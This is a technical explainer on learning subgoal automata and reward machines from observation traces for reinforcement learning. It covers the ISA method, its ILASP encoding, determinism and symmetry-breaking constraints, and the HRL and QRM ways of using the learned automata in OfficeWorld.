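# Learning finite automata from observation traces as reward specifications for reinforcement learning

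## Rewards that depend on history, and the automata that describe them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and reward. The reward usually depends only on the agent's current situation and latest action, but in many tasks success depends on what happened earlier in the episode, meaning one attempt at the task from start to finish. A finite automaton can keep track of this history. It is always in exactly one of a fixed number of states, and rules determine the next state from the current state and the input. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked; a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. In a reinforcement learning task, the inputs are events such as "at the coffee machine", and the current state records how much of the task the agent has done.

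An engineer can draw such an automaton by hand, or a program can infer it from the agent's record of events. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) describes an inference method called ISA (Induction of Subgoal Automata), which alternates between letting the agent act and relearning the automaton.

### Why the current position is not enough

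At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, arrives in a new state s′ and receives a number r, the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case a map from states to actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

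Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracketed term is the difference between a new estimate, which uses the reward just received, and the old one. The learning rate α sets the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate. With a finite table of states and actions, the estimates converge to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

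That guarantee requires a Markovian reward, which depends only on the last transition (s, a, s′). In the task "bring coffee to the office" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position, stepping down onto the office cell should earn 1 if the agent has already picked up coffee and 0 if it has not. The transition is the same in both cases, so no function of (s, a, s′) can give both rewards. In a corridor between the coffee machine and the office, the agent should also walk one way before it has coffee and the other way afterwards, but a policy over positions allows only one move per cell.

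For this task, adding a "has coffee" bit to the state is an easy fix. In general, somebody has to decide which facts about the past to add, and keeping the entire history produces far too many states to learn over. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) supports part of this argument with a proof that, for each of three ways of defining a task, there are environments and tasks for which no Markovian reward function exists. The proof doesn't show how common such tasks are. Plenty of tasks do have a Markovian reward function, and the paper gives efficient procedures that either construct one or establish that none exists.

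### OfficeWorld, observables and traces

The coffee task comes from a gridworld in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018). Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use the gridworld under the name OfficeWorld. Walls divide the 9 by 12 grid into rooms. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it moves into a wall. Some cells are marked as coffee (two cells), mail, the office, the locations A, B, C and D, or decorations (six cells). The agent picks up coffee or mail by stepping on the cell and delivers them by stepping on the office. If it steps on a decoration, the decoration breaks and the episode ends in failure.

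The eight kinds of mark are this environment's observables, which are high-level events that are either true or false at each step. The labelling function L maps what the agent sees, here the cell it stands on, to an observation, the set of observables true at that step. Most cells carry no mark, so most observations are the empty set {}. The user gives ISA both the observables and the labelling function. ISA assumes the labels are correct, which is hard to ensure outside a simulator.

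An observation trace is the sequence of observations from a whole episode, or from its start up to some step. Suppose the agent starts next to a coffee machine, steps left onto it, bumps into the wall, steps back right and walks down two cells to the office. Its trace is ⟨{}, {coffee}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩. The trace omits the agent's positions and actions, and with them everything specific to this grid's layout.

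Furelos-Blanco and colleagues define three tasks on the grid:

- Coffee: deliver coffee to the office.
- CoffeeMail: deliver both coffee and mail to the office.
- VisitABCD: visit A, B, C and D in that order.

Each task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and ends if the agent breaks a decoration. The tasks increase in difficulty, with two, three and four subgoals. The number of subgoals is the number of edges on the longest path, without repeated states, from the start of the task's smallest automaton to success. These automata have four, six and six states. CoffeeMail needs six because the agent may collect the two items in either order, so its automaton needs separate states for "nothing yet", "coffee only", "mail only" and "both", besides success and failure. VisitABCD also has six states, but its path to success is a single chain.

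This approach makes two assumptions. First, the agent's position and the history of observations must together be enough to predict what happens next. Second, the history of observations alone must determine whether the episode has ended and whether it ended in success. The second assumption is more demanding. If the delivery only counted when somebody was in the office, and no observable recorded whether anyone was there, two identical traces could end differently and no automaton over these observables could distinguish them.

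### The Coffee automaton

The smallest automaton for Coffee has four states: the initial state u0, in which the agent has achieved nothing; u1, in which it has coffee; the accepting state uA, for success; and the rejecting state uR, for failure. Five edges connect them, each labeled with a logical formula over the observables, in which ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

| From | To | Formula | Situation |
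|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | u1 | coffee ∧ ¬office | The agent picks up coffee away from the office |
| u0 | uA | coffee ∧ office | Coffee and office share a cell, so one step completes the task |
| u0 | uR | decoration ∧ ¬coffee | The agent breaks a decoration before it has coffee |
| u1 | uA | office | The agent arrives with coffee |
| u1 | uR | decoration ∧ ¬office | The agent breaks a decoration on the way |

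The second edge exists because ISA's experiments use many randomly generated grids, some of which put a coffee machine in the office cell. Most of the negated terms are there to keep the automaton deterministic, which means that no observation may satisfy formulas that lead from the same state to two different states. ISA ensures this by requiring that, for any two edges from one state to different states, some observable appears without negation in one formula and negated in the other.

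As a side effect, the formulas also specify transitions for observations that never occur. For example, from u1, an observation containing both the office and a decoration leads to success. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) drew a machine for the same task by hand in *Reward Machines* and labelled the corresponding edge office ∧ ¬decoration, which excludes that case. On ISA's grids a decoration never shares a cell with another mark, so the difference has no effect there.

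The trace from the previous section runs through the automaton as follows.

| Agent's move | Observation | State before | Formula satisfied | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | {} | u0 | none | u0 |
| left, onto the coffee machine | {coffee} | u0 | coffee ∧ ¬office | u1 |
| left, into the wall | {coffee} | u1 | none | u1 |
| right | {} | u1 | none | u1 |
| down | {} | u1 | none | u1 |
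| down, onto the office | {office} | u1 | office | uA |

If the agent had walked to the office first, the observation {office} would have satisfied no formula at u0, and the automaton would have stayed there. Reaching the same cell therefore counts as success in one automaton state but has no effect in another, so position alone cannot determine whether the agent has succeeded.

A subgoal automaton consists of a finite set of states U, a set of observables, one initial state, one accepting state, one rejecting state and a formula φ(u, u′) for each pair of different states. The next state, δ(u, O), is u′ if the observation O satisfies φ(u, u′), and remains u if O satisfies no formula on an outgoing edge, so loops don't have to be written out. A formula may be a disjunction (several alternatives joined by "or"), in which case each alternative counts as a separate edge between the same two states.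 The accepting and rejecting states have no outgoing edges, so the automaton stays in either one once it enters. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues call the formulas subgoals because each describes something the agent can try to bring about next.

### Three kinds of trace, and validity

ISA sorts traces by how they end. A goal trace ends in success, and a dead-end trace ends in failure. A trace is incomplete if the task has not ended, whether the agent is still moving or has used up its steps (250 per episode in the OfficeWorld experiments).

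An automaton accepts a trace if it is in the accepting state after the final observation, and rejects it if it is in the rejecting state. It is valid for a goal trace if it accepts the trace, for a dead-end trace if it rejects it, and for an incomplete trace if it does neither. The Coffee automaton is valid for the goal trace ⟨{coffee}, {}, {office}⟩, the dead-end trace ⟨{coffee}, {decoration}⟩ and the incomplete trace ⟨{office}, {}, {coffee}⟩, which leaves the automaton in u1.

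Without incomplete traces, a learner has no evidence that coffee matters. Consider an automaton with a single edge, from u0 to uA, labelled with the formula "office". It accepts the goal trace just given, and any other in which the agent delivers coffee, because each of them ends at the office. It also wrongly accepts the incomplete trace ⟨{office}⟩, in which the agent arrives without coffee.

### From automaton to reward

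Turning a subgoal automaton into a reward function takes one rule. When the automaton moves from u to u′, the reward r(u, u′) is 1 if u′ is the accepting state and u is not, and 0 in every other case. Q-learning then works over pairs of position and automaton state:

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [ r(u, u′) + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a) ], with u′ = δ(u, L(s′))

The reward is Markovian again over these pairs, so the usual convergence guarantee holds again. The table stays small. With 108 cells and four actions, it has 432 entries without the automaton and 864 for Coffee, where only u0 and u1 need entries because learning stops at uA and uR. The automaton state also serves as the agent's memory, so the agent can head for the coffee machine when in u0 and for the office when in u1 without storing anything else about the past.

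Discounting makes the return higher when the agent earns the reward sooner. In the example, the reward arrives on the fifth action, so with γ = 0.99, the value used in ISA's experiments, the return from the start is 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. Without the bump into the wall, the reward would arrive one action earlier and the return would be 0.99³, or about 0.970.

When ISA trains an agent this way, the reward in the update comes from the automaton, not the environment. The two rewards match if the automaton is right and the environment gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which Furelos-Blanco and colleagues assume. If the automaton is wrong, the agent trains on a wrong reward as long as that automaton is in use.

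The automaton distinguishes failure from an unfinished task, but the rule gives both a reward of 0, so an agent that breaks a decoration loses only its chance of earning a 1 later. A designer who considers breakage worse than running out of time needs to put different rewards on the edges.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads observations and outputs a reward on each transition. One function gives the automaton's next state and another gives the reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues first defined reward machines in 2018 in a more general form, in which each transition outputs a reward function over environment states and actions. They called the version with a fixed number per transition a simple reward machine.

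The original definition of a reward machine has no accepting or rejecting state, so a reward machine can describe a task that never ends. One example from Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2018 paper is a patrol of A, B, C and D, whose machine has four states. It outputs 0 and moves to the next state at A, B and C, then outputs 1 and returns to the start at D. VisitABCD requires the same visits in the same order, but reaching D leads to the accepting state and ends the episode.

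*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie et al., 2021) uses a repeating task in which the machine's memory matters even more. Pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. It earns a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and may then press the button again. A machine with four states can record whether there is a cookie and, once the agent has looked into one of the rooms, which room the cookie must be in.

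The two formalisms overlap heavily. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) single out reward machines that output 1 on entering a final state and 0 otherwise. A subgoal automaton with the reward rule above behaves the same way. More recently, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) brings the definitions closer by giving its reward machines an accepting and a rejecting state and sorting traces into goal, dead-end and incomplete, as ISA does.

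Both are limited to rewards that a finite number of states can track. A machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can also express rewards that depend on history, provided that a finite number of regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition) can tell the relevant histories apart. "Coffee, then office" is such a pattern, but "as many coffees as letters", with no upper bound, is not, because a finite set of states cannot hold an unlimited count.

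### Why learn the machines

Reward machines were first written by hand. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues observed that artificial agents do not naturally perceive reward. Somebody has to program the reward function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. An agent with access to that structure can learn faster. For example, if it enters the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but it can use the experience to improve its behaviour for the state in which it has coffee.

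The argument holds when the programmer has already worked out the stages of the task. Often the environment can signal success or failure even though nobody has specified the steps that lead to it. Xu and colleagues wrote that assuming the agent knows the machine is unrealistic in many practical situations, and that even a known reward function can be awkward to encode as a machine. In their example, a car receives a reward of 1 at the end of a drive only if it reached its destination and obeyed the right-of-way rules at every intersection. The rules can be stated in a sentence or two, but the machine has to track the type of road, whether the car has already stopped, and any past violation.

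Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) make the same case more strongly in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, arguing that writing the transitions by hand is laborious and prone to errors that can lead to unintended robot behaviour. Learning the machine does not remove all the manual work. Krug and Neider (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that the user of a reward machine still has to create a suitable labelling function for each environment and task.

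## Learning an automaton from traces by logical search

ISA's learner takes a set of automaton states, the set of observables, the traces collected so far (each marked as goal, dead-end or incomplete), and an edge limit κ, which is the largest number of parallel edges allowed from one state to another. It outputs a set of edges and formulas that makes the automaton valid for every trace. Many automata usually qualify, and the learner returns one that takes the fewest rules to write down.

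Furelos-Blanco and colleagues described traces and automata in a logic programming language. They used ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs), a general system that learns logic programs from examples, to do the search instead of writing their own algorithm.

### Answer set programming and ILASP

In answer set programming (ASP), a programmer states a problem as logical rules and a solver finds the solutions. Here is a program of three rules:

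```
wait :- not walk.
walk :- not wait, green.
green.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The second rule makes `walk` true if `green` is true and nothing makes `wait` true. The third has no conditions, so it is a fact. A rule with nothing to the left of `:-` is a constraint, and it rules out any solution in which its conditions hold.

A solution is called an answer set. To test whether a set of statements is an answer set, we delete every rule with a condition "not x" for some x in the set, then delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. The set is an answer set if it is the smallest set that satisfies the resulting rules. The program above has two answer sets, {wait, green} and {walk, green}. Without the fact `green`, it has only {wait}.

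Conversely, ILASP finds rules that produce the desired answer sets. It needs background knowledge (rules already known), a list of candidate rules and examples. Each example lists the statements an answer set must contain and those it must not contain to match it. An example can also have a context, a set of extra facts that hold only for that example. A positive example requires at least one matching answer set, and a negative example allows none.

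The traffic-light program is a small learning task from Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, with words in place of their letters. The background knowledge is `wait :- not walk`, and there are four candidate rules:

```
walk.
walk :- not wait.
walk :- wait, green.
walk :- not wait, green.
```

When the light is green, the examples require one answer set with waiting only and another with walking only. When the light is not green, some answer set must include waiting and none may include walking. The first candidate makes waiting impossible. The second allows walking without a green light. The third has no answer set under a green light, because waiting would make walking true, and walking would block the only rule that makes waiting true. The fourth fits every example, so ILASP returns it.

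When several sets of rules fit, ILASP returns one with the fewest literals, which are statements or their negations (ILASP manual, *Specifying a Learning Task*). *Inductive general game playing* (2019) notes that many similar systems do not guarantee a shortest set.

### Running an automaton inside the logic

ISA turns each trace into facts. The goal trace ⟨{coffee}, {}, {office}⟩ becomes:

```
obs(coffee,0).  obs(office,2).
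step(0).  step(1).  step(2).  last(2).
```

The numbers are time steps. The empty observation at step 1 produces no `obs` fact, but `step(1)` still records that time passed.

Eight fixed rules run any automaton over any trace. They belong to the background knowledge, so ILASP never has to learn what an automaton is. With plainer names than in the original, they are:

```
fires(X,Y,E,T) :- edge(X,Y,E), not blocked(X,Y,E,T), step(T).
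leaves(X,T)    :- fires(X,_,_,T).
next(X,Y,T)    :- fires(X,Y,_,T).
next(X,X,T)    :- not leaves(X,T), state(X), step(T).
at(0,u0).
at(T+1,Y)      :- at(T,X), next(X,Y,T).
accept         :- last(T), at(T+1,uA).
reject         :- last(T), at(T+1,uR).
```

Capital letters are variables, and an underscore stands for any value. An edge E from X to Y fires at step T unless something blocks it. If an edge fires, the automaton moves from X to Y, and if none does, it stays in X. It starts in u0 and follows these moves to the end of the trace. The last two rules then check which state it is in.

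What remains is to say which edges exist and what blocks them. The edge from u0 to u1 in the Coffee automaton, with the formula coffee ∧ ¬office, takes three rules:

```
edge(u0,u1,1).
blocked(u0,u1,1,T) :- not obs(coffee,T), step(T).
blocked(u0,u1,1,T) :- obs(office,T), step(T).
```

The 1 is the edge's number, which distinguishes parallel edges when κ is above 1. On the example trace, neither blocking rule applies at step 0, because the agent is at the coffee machine and not at the office. The edge fires, so the automaton is in u1 at step 1. The empty observation blocks both edges out of u1, so the automaton stays there. At step 2 the edge labelled "office" fires, the automaton enters uA, and `accept` becomes true.

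Each trace then becomes one positive example, with the trace's facts as its context. The example for a goal trace requires `accept` and excludes `reject`, the example for a dead-end trace does the reverse, and the example for an incomplete trace excludes both. ISA uses no negative examples. ILASP's *Partial Interpretations* describes contexts as suited to problems like this, where one general program must work with the facts of many separate instances.

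Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that a set of candidate rules solves the ILASP task exactly when the corresponding automaton is valid for all the traces. The proof is simple because, unlike `wait` and `walk`, no statement in the encoding depends on its own negation. Each trace therefore has a single answer set, which records one run of the automaton.

ISA accepts only automata that fit all the traces, so a wrongly labelled trace constrains the result as much as a correct one. ILASP can attach a finite penalty to an example and leave it unexplained if explaining it would add more to the objective than the penalty. However, an example with no stated penalty has infinite weight, as *A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming* (2022) explains.

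### The candidate rules

Edges can start only in non-terminal states, which are all the states except uA and uR, and must lead to a different state. Each possible edge contributes one `edge` fact and two blocking rules per observable, one for when the observable is present and one for when it is absent. The number of candidate rules is therefore:

(non-terminal states) × (states − 1) × κ × (1 + 2 × observables)

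For Coffee, with four states, eight observables and κ = 1, this gives 2 × 3 × 1 × 17 = 102 candidates. The finished Coffee automaton uses 14 of them (five `edge` facts and nine blocking rules). The count is proportional to κ and grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The six-state automata for CoffeeMail and VisitABCD each have 340 candidates.

The search is over subsets of the 102 rules, of which there are 2¹⁰², or about 5 × 10³⁰. Many subsets describe the same automaton, since a blocking rule has no effect if its edge is absent, so counting formulas gives a better idea of the problem's size. Each of the six pairs of states has either no edge or an edge whose formula contains each of the eight observables plain, negated or not at all, which makes 3⁸ + 1 = 6,562 possibilities per pair. Together, the six pairs allow about 8 × 10²² automata, far too many to test one at a time.

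Learning when an edge is blocked, rather than when it fires, shortens the list of candidate rules. A conjunction fails as soon as any one of its literals fails, so each literal can have its own short rule. With eight observables, 16 such rules per edge are enough to build every formula. If the learner learned when an edge fires, coffee ∧ ¬office would be a single rule with two conditions, and every other combination of conditions would need its own candidate, for a total of 3⁸ = 6,561 per edge. The maximum rule length that ILASP requires would reduce this number, but nobody knows in advance how many literals a formula will need.

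The user therefore limits the number of parallel edges rather than the length of the formulas. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (November 2026) builds on the same encoding and learns the blocking conditions for the same reason.

ISA's 2021 experiments used version 2 of ILASP, which translates the whole learning task into one large answer set program. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) describes the main technique, which gives every candidate rule a flag that switches it on or off. The solver looks for a setting of the flags that satisfies all the examples while keeping the total length of the switched-on rules as short as possible. Coffee has 102 flags. According to *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021), later versions of ILASP instead build up constraints that every solution must satisfy.

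ILASP minimises the length of the rules, not the number of states. The caller fixes the set of states beforehand, and a further constraint requires each state to be reachable from u0, so the learner cannot leave any unused. The automaton therefore has the fewest possible states only if the caller supplied the smallest number that works.

### Keeping the automaton deterministic

The rules so far allow two edges to fire at once. If they led to different states, the automaton would be in both, and the agent would not know which stage of the task it had reached.

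ISA prevents this by requiring the formulas on such edges to contradict each other on some observable, with one requiring it to be true and the other false. Two conjunctions of literals can only exclude each other this way, so the requirement is no stricter than necessary. Parallel edges are exempt because they lead to the same state, so it doesn't matter which one fires.

The constraint applies to the formulas themselves, whatever the traces contain. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues translate each blocking rule into a fact such as "coffee appears plain on edge 1 from u0 to u1", and then forbid any pair of edges whose formulas don't contradict each other. They use a feature of ILASP called meta-program injection to apply the constraint during the search, because completing each automaton before checking it would take a lot of computation.

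The constraint adds negated literals to the formulas. The Coffee automaton has three, but only the ¬office on the edge from u0 to u1 makes a difference on ISA's grids. The other two exclude combinations that never occur on those grids. A reader could easily take decoration ∧ ¬office in the diagram to mean that breaking a decoration in the office is harmless, but the literal is there only to satisfy the constraint.

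Furelos-Blanco and colleagues ran into a related problem when they started learning a policy for one formula from the policy for a similar one. Measuring similarity by positive literals alone worked better than also counting negated ones, because the negations usually came from the determinism constraint and gave little information about the subgoal.

*Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) used a weaker constraint than the 2021 version, which guarantees determinism for every possible observation. The 2019 constraint prevented two edges from firing together only at steps that occurred in the collected traces. If the agent later met an observation that fired both, ISA treated the trace as a counterexample and learned a new automaton. This allowed the automaton to omit negations for unseen combinations, but risked more interruptions.

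### One representation for each automaton

The names of the intermediate states are arbitrary. VisitABCD has three, u1, u2 and u3, which can exchange names in 3! = 6 ways. Each naming is a different set of rules for ILASP, though the automaton is the same. Edge numbers multiply the copies. With κ = 2, each of the five edges in the Coffee automaton can be numbered 1 or 2, so there are 2⁵ = 32 versions. Without a safeguard, the search can visit all these copies separately.

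Symmetry breaking adds constraints that leave one copy of each automaton. ISA's constraints number the states in the order in which a breadth-first search from u0 would reach them. Such a search visits all the states one edge away from the start, then those two edges away, and so on. To settle the order among several edges out of one state, ISA compares their formulas as follows:

1. Give every observable a position in a list, and then give every negated observable a position after those. Eight observables make 16 positions.
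2. Write each formula as a string of 16 digits, with a 1 for each literal it contains and a 0 elsewhere.
3. Follow the edge with the lower string first, comparing the strings digit by digit from the left.

In CoffeeMail, for example, the edge from u0 to the state "coffee only" has a formula containing coffee ∧ ¬mail, and the edge from u0 to "mail only" has one containing mail ∧ ¬coffee. If coffee has the first position, the "coffee only" string starts with 1 and the "mail only" string with 0. The search reaches "mail only" first, so that state must be u1 and "coffee only" must be u2. The constraints exclude the same automaton with these two names swapped. The accepting and rejecting states have fixed names and are not numbered.

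Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that this order is unique for any graph with a start node from which every node is reachable, provided no node has two outgoing edges with the same label. The other constraints already guarantee these conditions. Determinism prevents identical formulas on edges to different states, and a shortest set of rules never repeats an edge between the same two states. The search therefore excludes only duplicates and can still find a version of every automaton that fits the traces.

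The 2019 version of ISA used a simpler scheme that required every trace to visit states in increasing numerical order. This was enough to fix the numbering in VisitABCD, where a successful trace passes through all the intermediate states. In CoffeeMail, no trace visits both "coffee only" and "mail only", so those two states could still swap numbers. The newer constraints are optional, and they make learning about ten times faster on some OfficeWorld tasks.

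### An inference by hand

Six short traces are enough to produce the Coffee automaton. They leave out empty observations, as most of ISA's experiments do. As in those experiments, every edge must have a formula, and every formula must contain at least one plain literal. With κ = 1, the learner proceeds as follows.

| New trace | Kind | A smallest automaton that fits all traces so far | Rules used |
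|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ | goal | u0 → uA: coffee | 2 of 17 |
| ⟨{coffee}⟩ | incomplete | u0 → uA: office | 2 of 17 |
| ⟨{office}⟩ | incomplete | u0 → u1: coffee; u1 → uA: office | 4 of 68 |
| ⟨{decoration}⟩ | dead-end | the same, plus u0 → uR: decoration ∧ ¬coffee | 7 of 102 |
| ⟨{coffee}, {decoration}⟩ | dead-end | the same, plus u1 → uR: decoration ∧ ¬office | 10 of 102 |
| ⟨{coffee, office}⟩ | goal | the same, plus u0 → uA: coffee ∧ office, with u0 → u1 now coffee ∧ ¬office | 14 of 102 |

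The number of candidates starts at 17 because ISA leaves out the rejecting state until it has a dead-end trace, and two states allow only one edge. After the first trace, "coffee" and "office" are equally good labels for that edge because both lead to uA by the end of the trace. If ILASP returns "coffee", the automaton enters uA the next time the agent steps on a coffee machine, although the task is still going on. The incomplete trace ⟨{coffee}⟩ then rules out that label, and "office" is the only single plain literal that still fits.

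Then the agent walks into the office without coffee, and the incomplete trace ⟨{office}⟩ rules out "office" as well. No other formula on an edge from u0 to uA works, because the edge would have to fire on {coffee} or {office} to accept the goal trace, and the two incomplete traces rule out both. Parallel edges have the same problem, so the automaton needs another state.

With u1 available, there are 68 candidates. The goal trace has two observations and the automaton has to make two moves, so {coffee} must lead from u0 to u1 and {office} from u1 to uA. The shortest formulas that do this are "coffee" and "office". Without the ban on edges that lack formulas, ILASP could fit all three traces with two bare `edge` facts instead of four rules, but the resulting automaton would accept any trace with two or more observations.

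The first dead-end trace introduces uR and raises the number of candidates to 102. The new edge from u0, labelled "decoration", and the existing one, labelled "coffee", must be mutually exclusive. Adding ¬coffee to the new formula or ¬decoration to the old one takes one literal either way, so ILASP may return either. The second dead-end trace creates the same choice at u1.

In the last trace, the agent finds coffee in the office. The automaton only reaches u1, but the episode has ended in success, so u0 needs a direct edge to uA. The formula on that edge must be true for {coffee, office} but false for {coffee} and {office} separately, so it must contain both observables. The edge from u0 to u1 can contradict this formula only by adding ¬office. There is no longer a choice at u0, because a single ¬coffee on the edge to uR contradicts both of the other edges, while the alternative would require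 adding ¬decoration to each of them.

Two ways to label the edges at u1 remain. The first uses "office" and "decoration ∧ ¬office", which gives the Coffee automaton described earlier. The second uses "office ∧ ¬decoration" and "decoration", as in Toro Icarte and colleagues' hand-drawn machine. Both options use 14 rules, and no trace from these grids can distinguish them.

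## Alternating between acting and relearning the automaton

The six traces in the hand-worked Coffee example came in a convenient order. In a real run, traces come from an agent that is still learning to act, and the current automaton influences where that agent goes. ISA therefore lets the agent act and improve its policy, and learns a new automaton whenever the current one misclassifies a trace.

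### The loop

ISA begins with an automaton that has no edges, so it stays in u0 whatever the agent does. Each episode then runs as follows:

1. The automaton starts in u0 and reads the first observation. If the agent starts on a coffee machine, the Coffee automaton moves to u1 at once.
2. The agent picks an action based on its position and the automaton state. ISA adds the resulting observation to the trace, and the automaton moves to its next state.
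3. ISA compares the automaton state with the environment's signal about whether the task has ended, and how. If they agree, the agent updates its Q-values and carries on.
4. If they disagree, the trace so far is a counterexample. ISA stores it, learns a new automaton and ends the episode.

They disagree in any of these three situations:

- The agent has reached the goal, but the automaton is not in uA.
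- The task has ended in failure, but the automaton is not in uR.
- The task is still going on, but the automaton is in uA or uR.

In the hand-worked example, the automaton whose only edge was labelled "coffee" failed in this last way. ISA makes the comparison at every step, so a counterexample always ends at the first observation where the automaton is wrong.

ISA stores only the counterexamples, which keeps the learner's input small. A later automaton can therefore misclassify a trace that an earlier one classified correctly. ISA detects the error only if the agent produces the trace again.

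To learn a new automaton, ISA first looks for one with as many states as the previous automaton. If ILASP finds that no automaton of that size fits the stored traces, ISA adds a state and tries again, which is called iterative deepening. In the Coffee example, the incomplete trace ⟨{office}⟩ ruled out every automaton with only u0 and uA, so ISA would have added u1.

### Waiting for the first success

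An agent that moves at random in OfficeWorld often breaks a decoration long before it delivers anything. Many of these failures contradict the current automaton, so a learner run from the start would keep revising the edges to the rejecting state uR before any trace had reached the goal. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues got better results by waiting to run the learner until the stored counterexamples included a goal trace.

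Until then, the agent has neither a reward nor a useful automaton, so it has to complete the task once by chance. Training on many random grids makes this easier, because some have everything the agent needs close together. The agent runs one episode on each grid in turn, and the automaton it learns from an easy grid then helps it on the harder ones.

### Guarantees and their conditions

As long as the learner finishes in time, each new automaton has the fewest states that can fit the stored traces with the given κ. ISA tries a larger size only after ILASP has shown that no automaton of the current size fits the traces, and adding more traces cannot change that result.

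The size of the smallest automaton depends on κ. For the task "visit A or B, then C", where no two locations share a cell, three states (u0, u1 and uA) are enough with κ = 2, because parallel edges labelled "A" and "B" can lead from u0 to u1. With κ = 1, A and B need separate intermediate states, so the automaton needs four. The simpler task "visit A or B" has no automaton with κ = 1, because both {A} and {B} must lead directly from u0 to uA, and no conjunction with an un-negated literal is true for both. ISA would keep adding states without finding a solution until the learner ran out of time.

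The other guarantee is that ISA relearns only a finite number of times. It holds if the hypothesis space, the set of automata the learner can return, is finite and contains a target automaton that classifies every possible trace correctly. Because the target fits every trace, ISA never needs more states than the target has. Only finitely many automata are possible when the number of states, the observables and κ are all limited.

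The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that ISA relearns forever and produces automata A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, where each Aᵢ misclassifies a new counterexample eᵢ. The hypothesis space is finite, so some automaton must appear twice, as Aᵢ and later as Aⱼ. But ISA had already stored eᵢ when it learned Aⱼ, so Aⱼ classifies eᵢ correctly, which is impossible because Aᵢ is the same automaton and misclassifies it.

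This bound is very loose. The space for Coffee contains about 8 × 10²² automata, while ISA needed about nine counterexamples on average in the 2021 experiments. The theorem also does not limit how many episodes pass between counterexamples. If the agent never produces a trace that would expose a mistake, ISA can end up with an overgeneral automaton, which accepts sequences that do not complete the task.

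### One option per edge, with a controller

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested two ways for the agent to use the automaton, both of which rely on options. An option is a policy for part of a task, with rules for where it can start and when it stops.

In hierarchical reinforcement learning (HRL), the agent learns one option for each edge, with the goal of making that edge's formula true. Each automaton state has a controller that chooses among the options for the state's outgoing edges. The chosen option runs until the formula on any of those edges becomes true or the episode ends. In Coffee, the controller at u0 has three options: get coffee away from the office, reach a cell with both coffee and the office, or break a decoration. It has to learn not to choose the third, and the second is useless on grids with no coffee machine in the office.

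Each option learns from its own reward, which is 1 when its formula becomes true and 0 otherwise. In a guided version, HRL-G, an option also loses 0.01 per ordinary step and receives a penalty equal to the maximum episode length for a dead end (250 in OfficeWorld). The controller learns from the task's reward:

Q_u(s, ω) ← Q_u(s, ω) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q_u′(s′, ω′) − Q_u(s, ω) ]

Here ω is the option that the controller chose in automaton state u, k is the number of steps the option took, and r is the discounted reward collected over those steps. The option ended at position s′ in automaton state u′, and the maximum is over the options ω′ available in u′.

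HRL can learn a longer route than necessary because each option is trained only to reach its own subgoal. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 8 steps from the office, and another is 4 steps from the agent and 2 from the office. The coffee option learns to go to the nearer machine, so the delivery takes 11 steps instead of 6.

### One Q-function per automaton state

The alternative is QRM (Q-learning for reward machines), which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. It keeps a separate Q-function, Q_u, for each automaton state u to estimate the return for the rest of the task. It uses the update already given for pairs of position and automaton state, with Q_u(s, a) in place of Q(s, u, a). After every step, the agent applies this update for every non-terminal state u, including those the automaton is not in.

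Suppose the agent steps into the office without coffee. All Q-values are still 0, and the learning rate α is 0.1. The automaton is in u0 and stays there, so the reward is 0 and Q_u0 does not change. From u1, the same step would have led to uA with a reward of 1, so the agent raises Q_u1 for that position and action to 0.1 and starts learning where to deliver coffee before it has carried any.

QRM updates the values for one automaton state using the values for the next state, so the values at u0 reflect the walk to the office as well as the walk to the coffee machine. QRM can therefore learn the 6-step route in the example with two machines. With a finite table of values, it converges to an optimal policy in the limit.

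### What the agent forgets

After each relearning, the agent has to adapt its Q-values to an automaton with different states and edges. HRL restarts its controllers from scratch, but it stores each option's values under the option's formula so it can reuse them whenever a new automaton contains that formula. For a formula it hasn't seen, it copies the values of the stored formula that shares the most plain literals. In the two gridworlds, the agent also keeps training options whose formulas are not in the current automaton, in case they appear in a later one.

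QRM resets all its Q-functions when a new automaton is learned. The Q-function for one automaton state may lead the agent to different subgoals from different parts of the grid, so it is unclear which of its values would remain useful in the new automaton. Xu and colleagues carry Q-functions over from old states to new ones that give the same rewards on all the stored counterexamples. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues decided against this because equal rewards do not show that two policies lead to the same subgoals.

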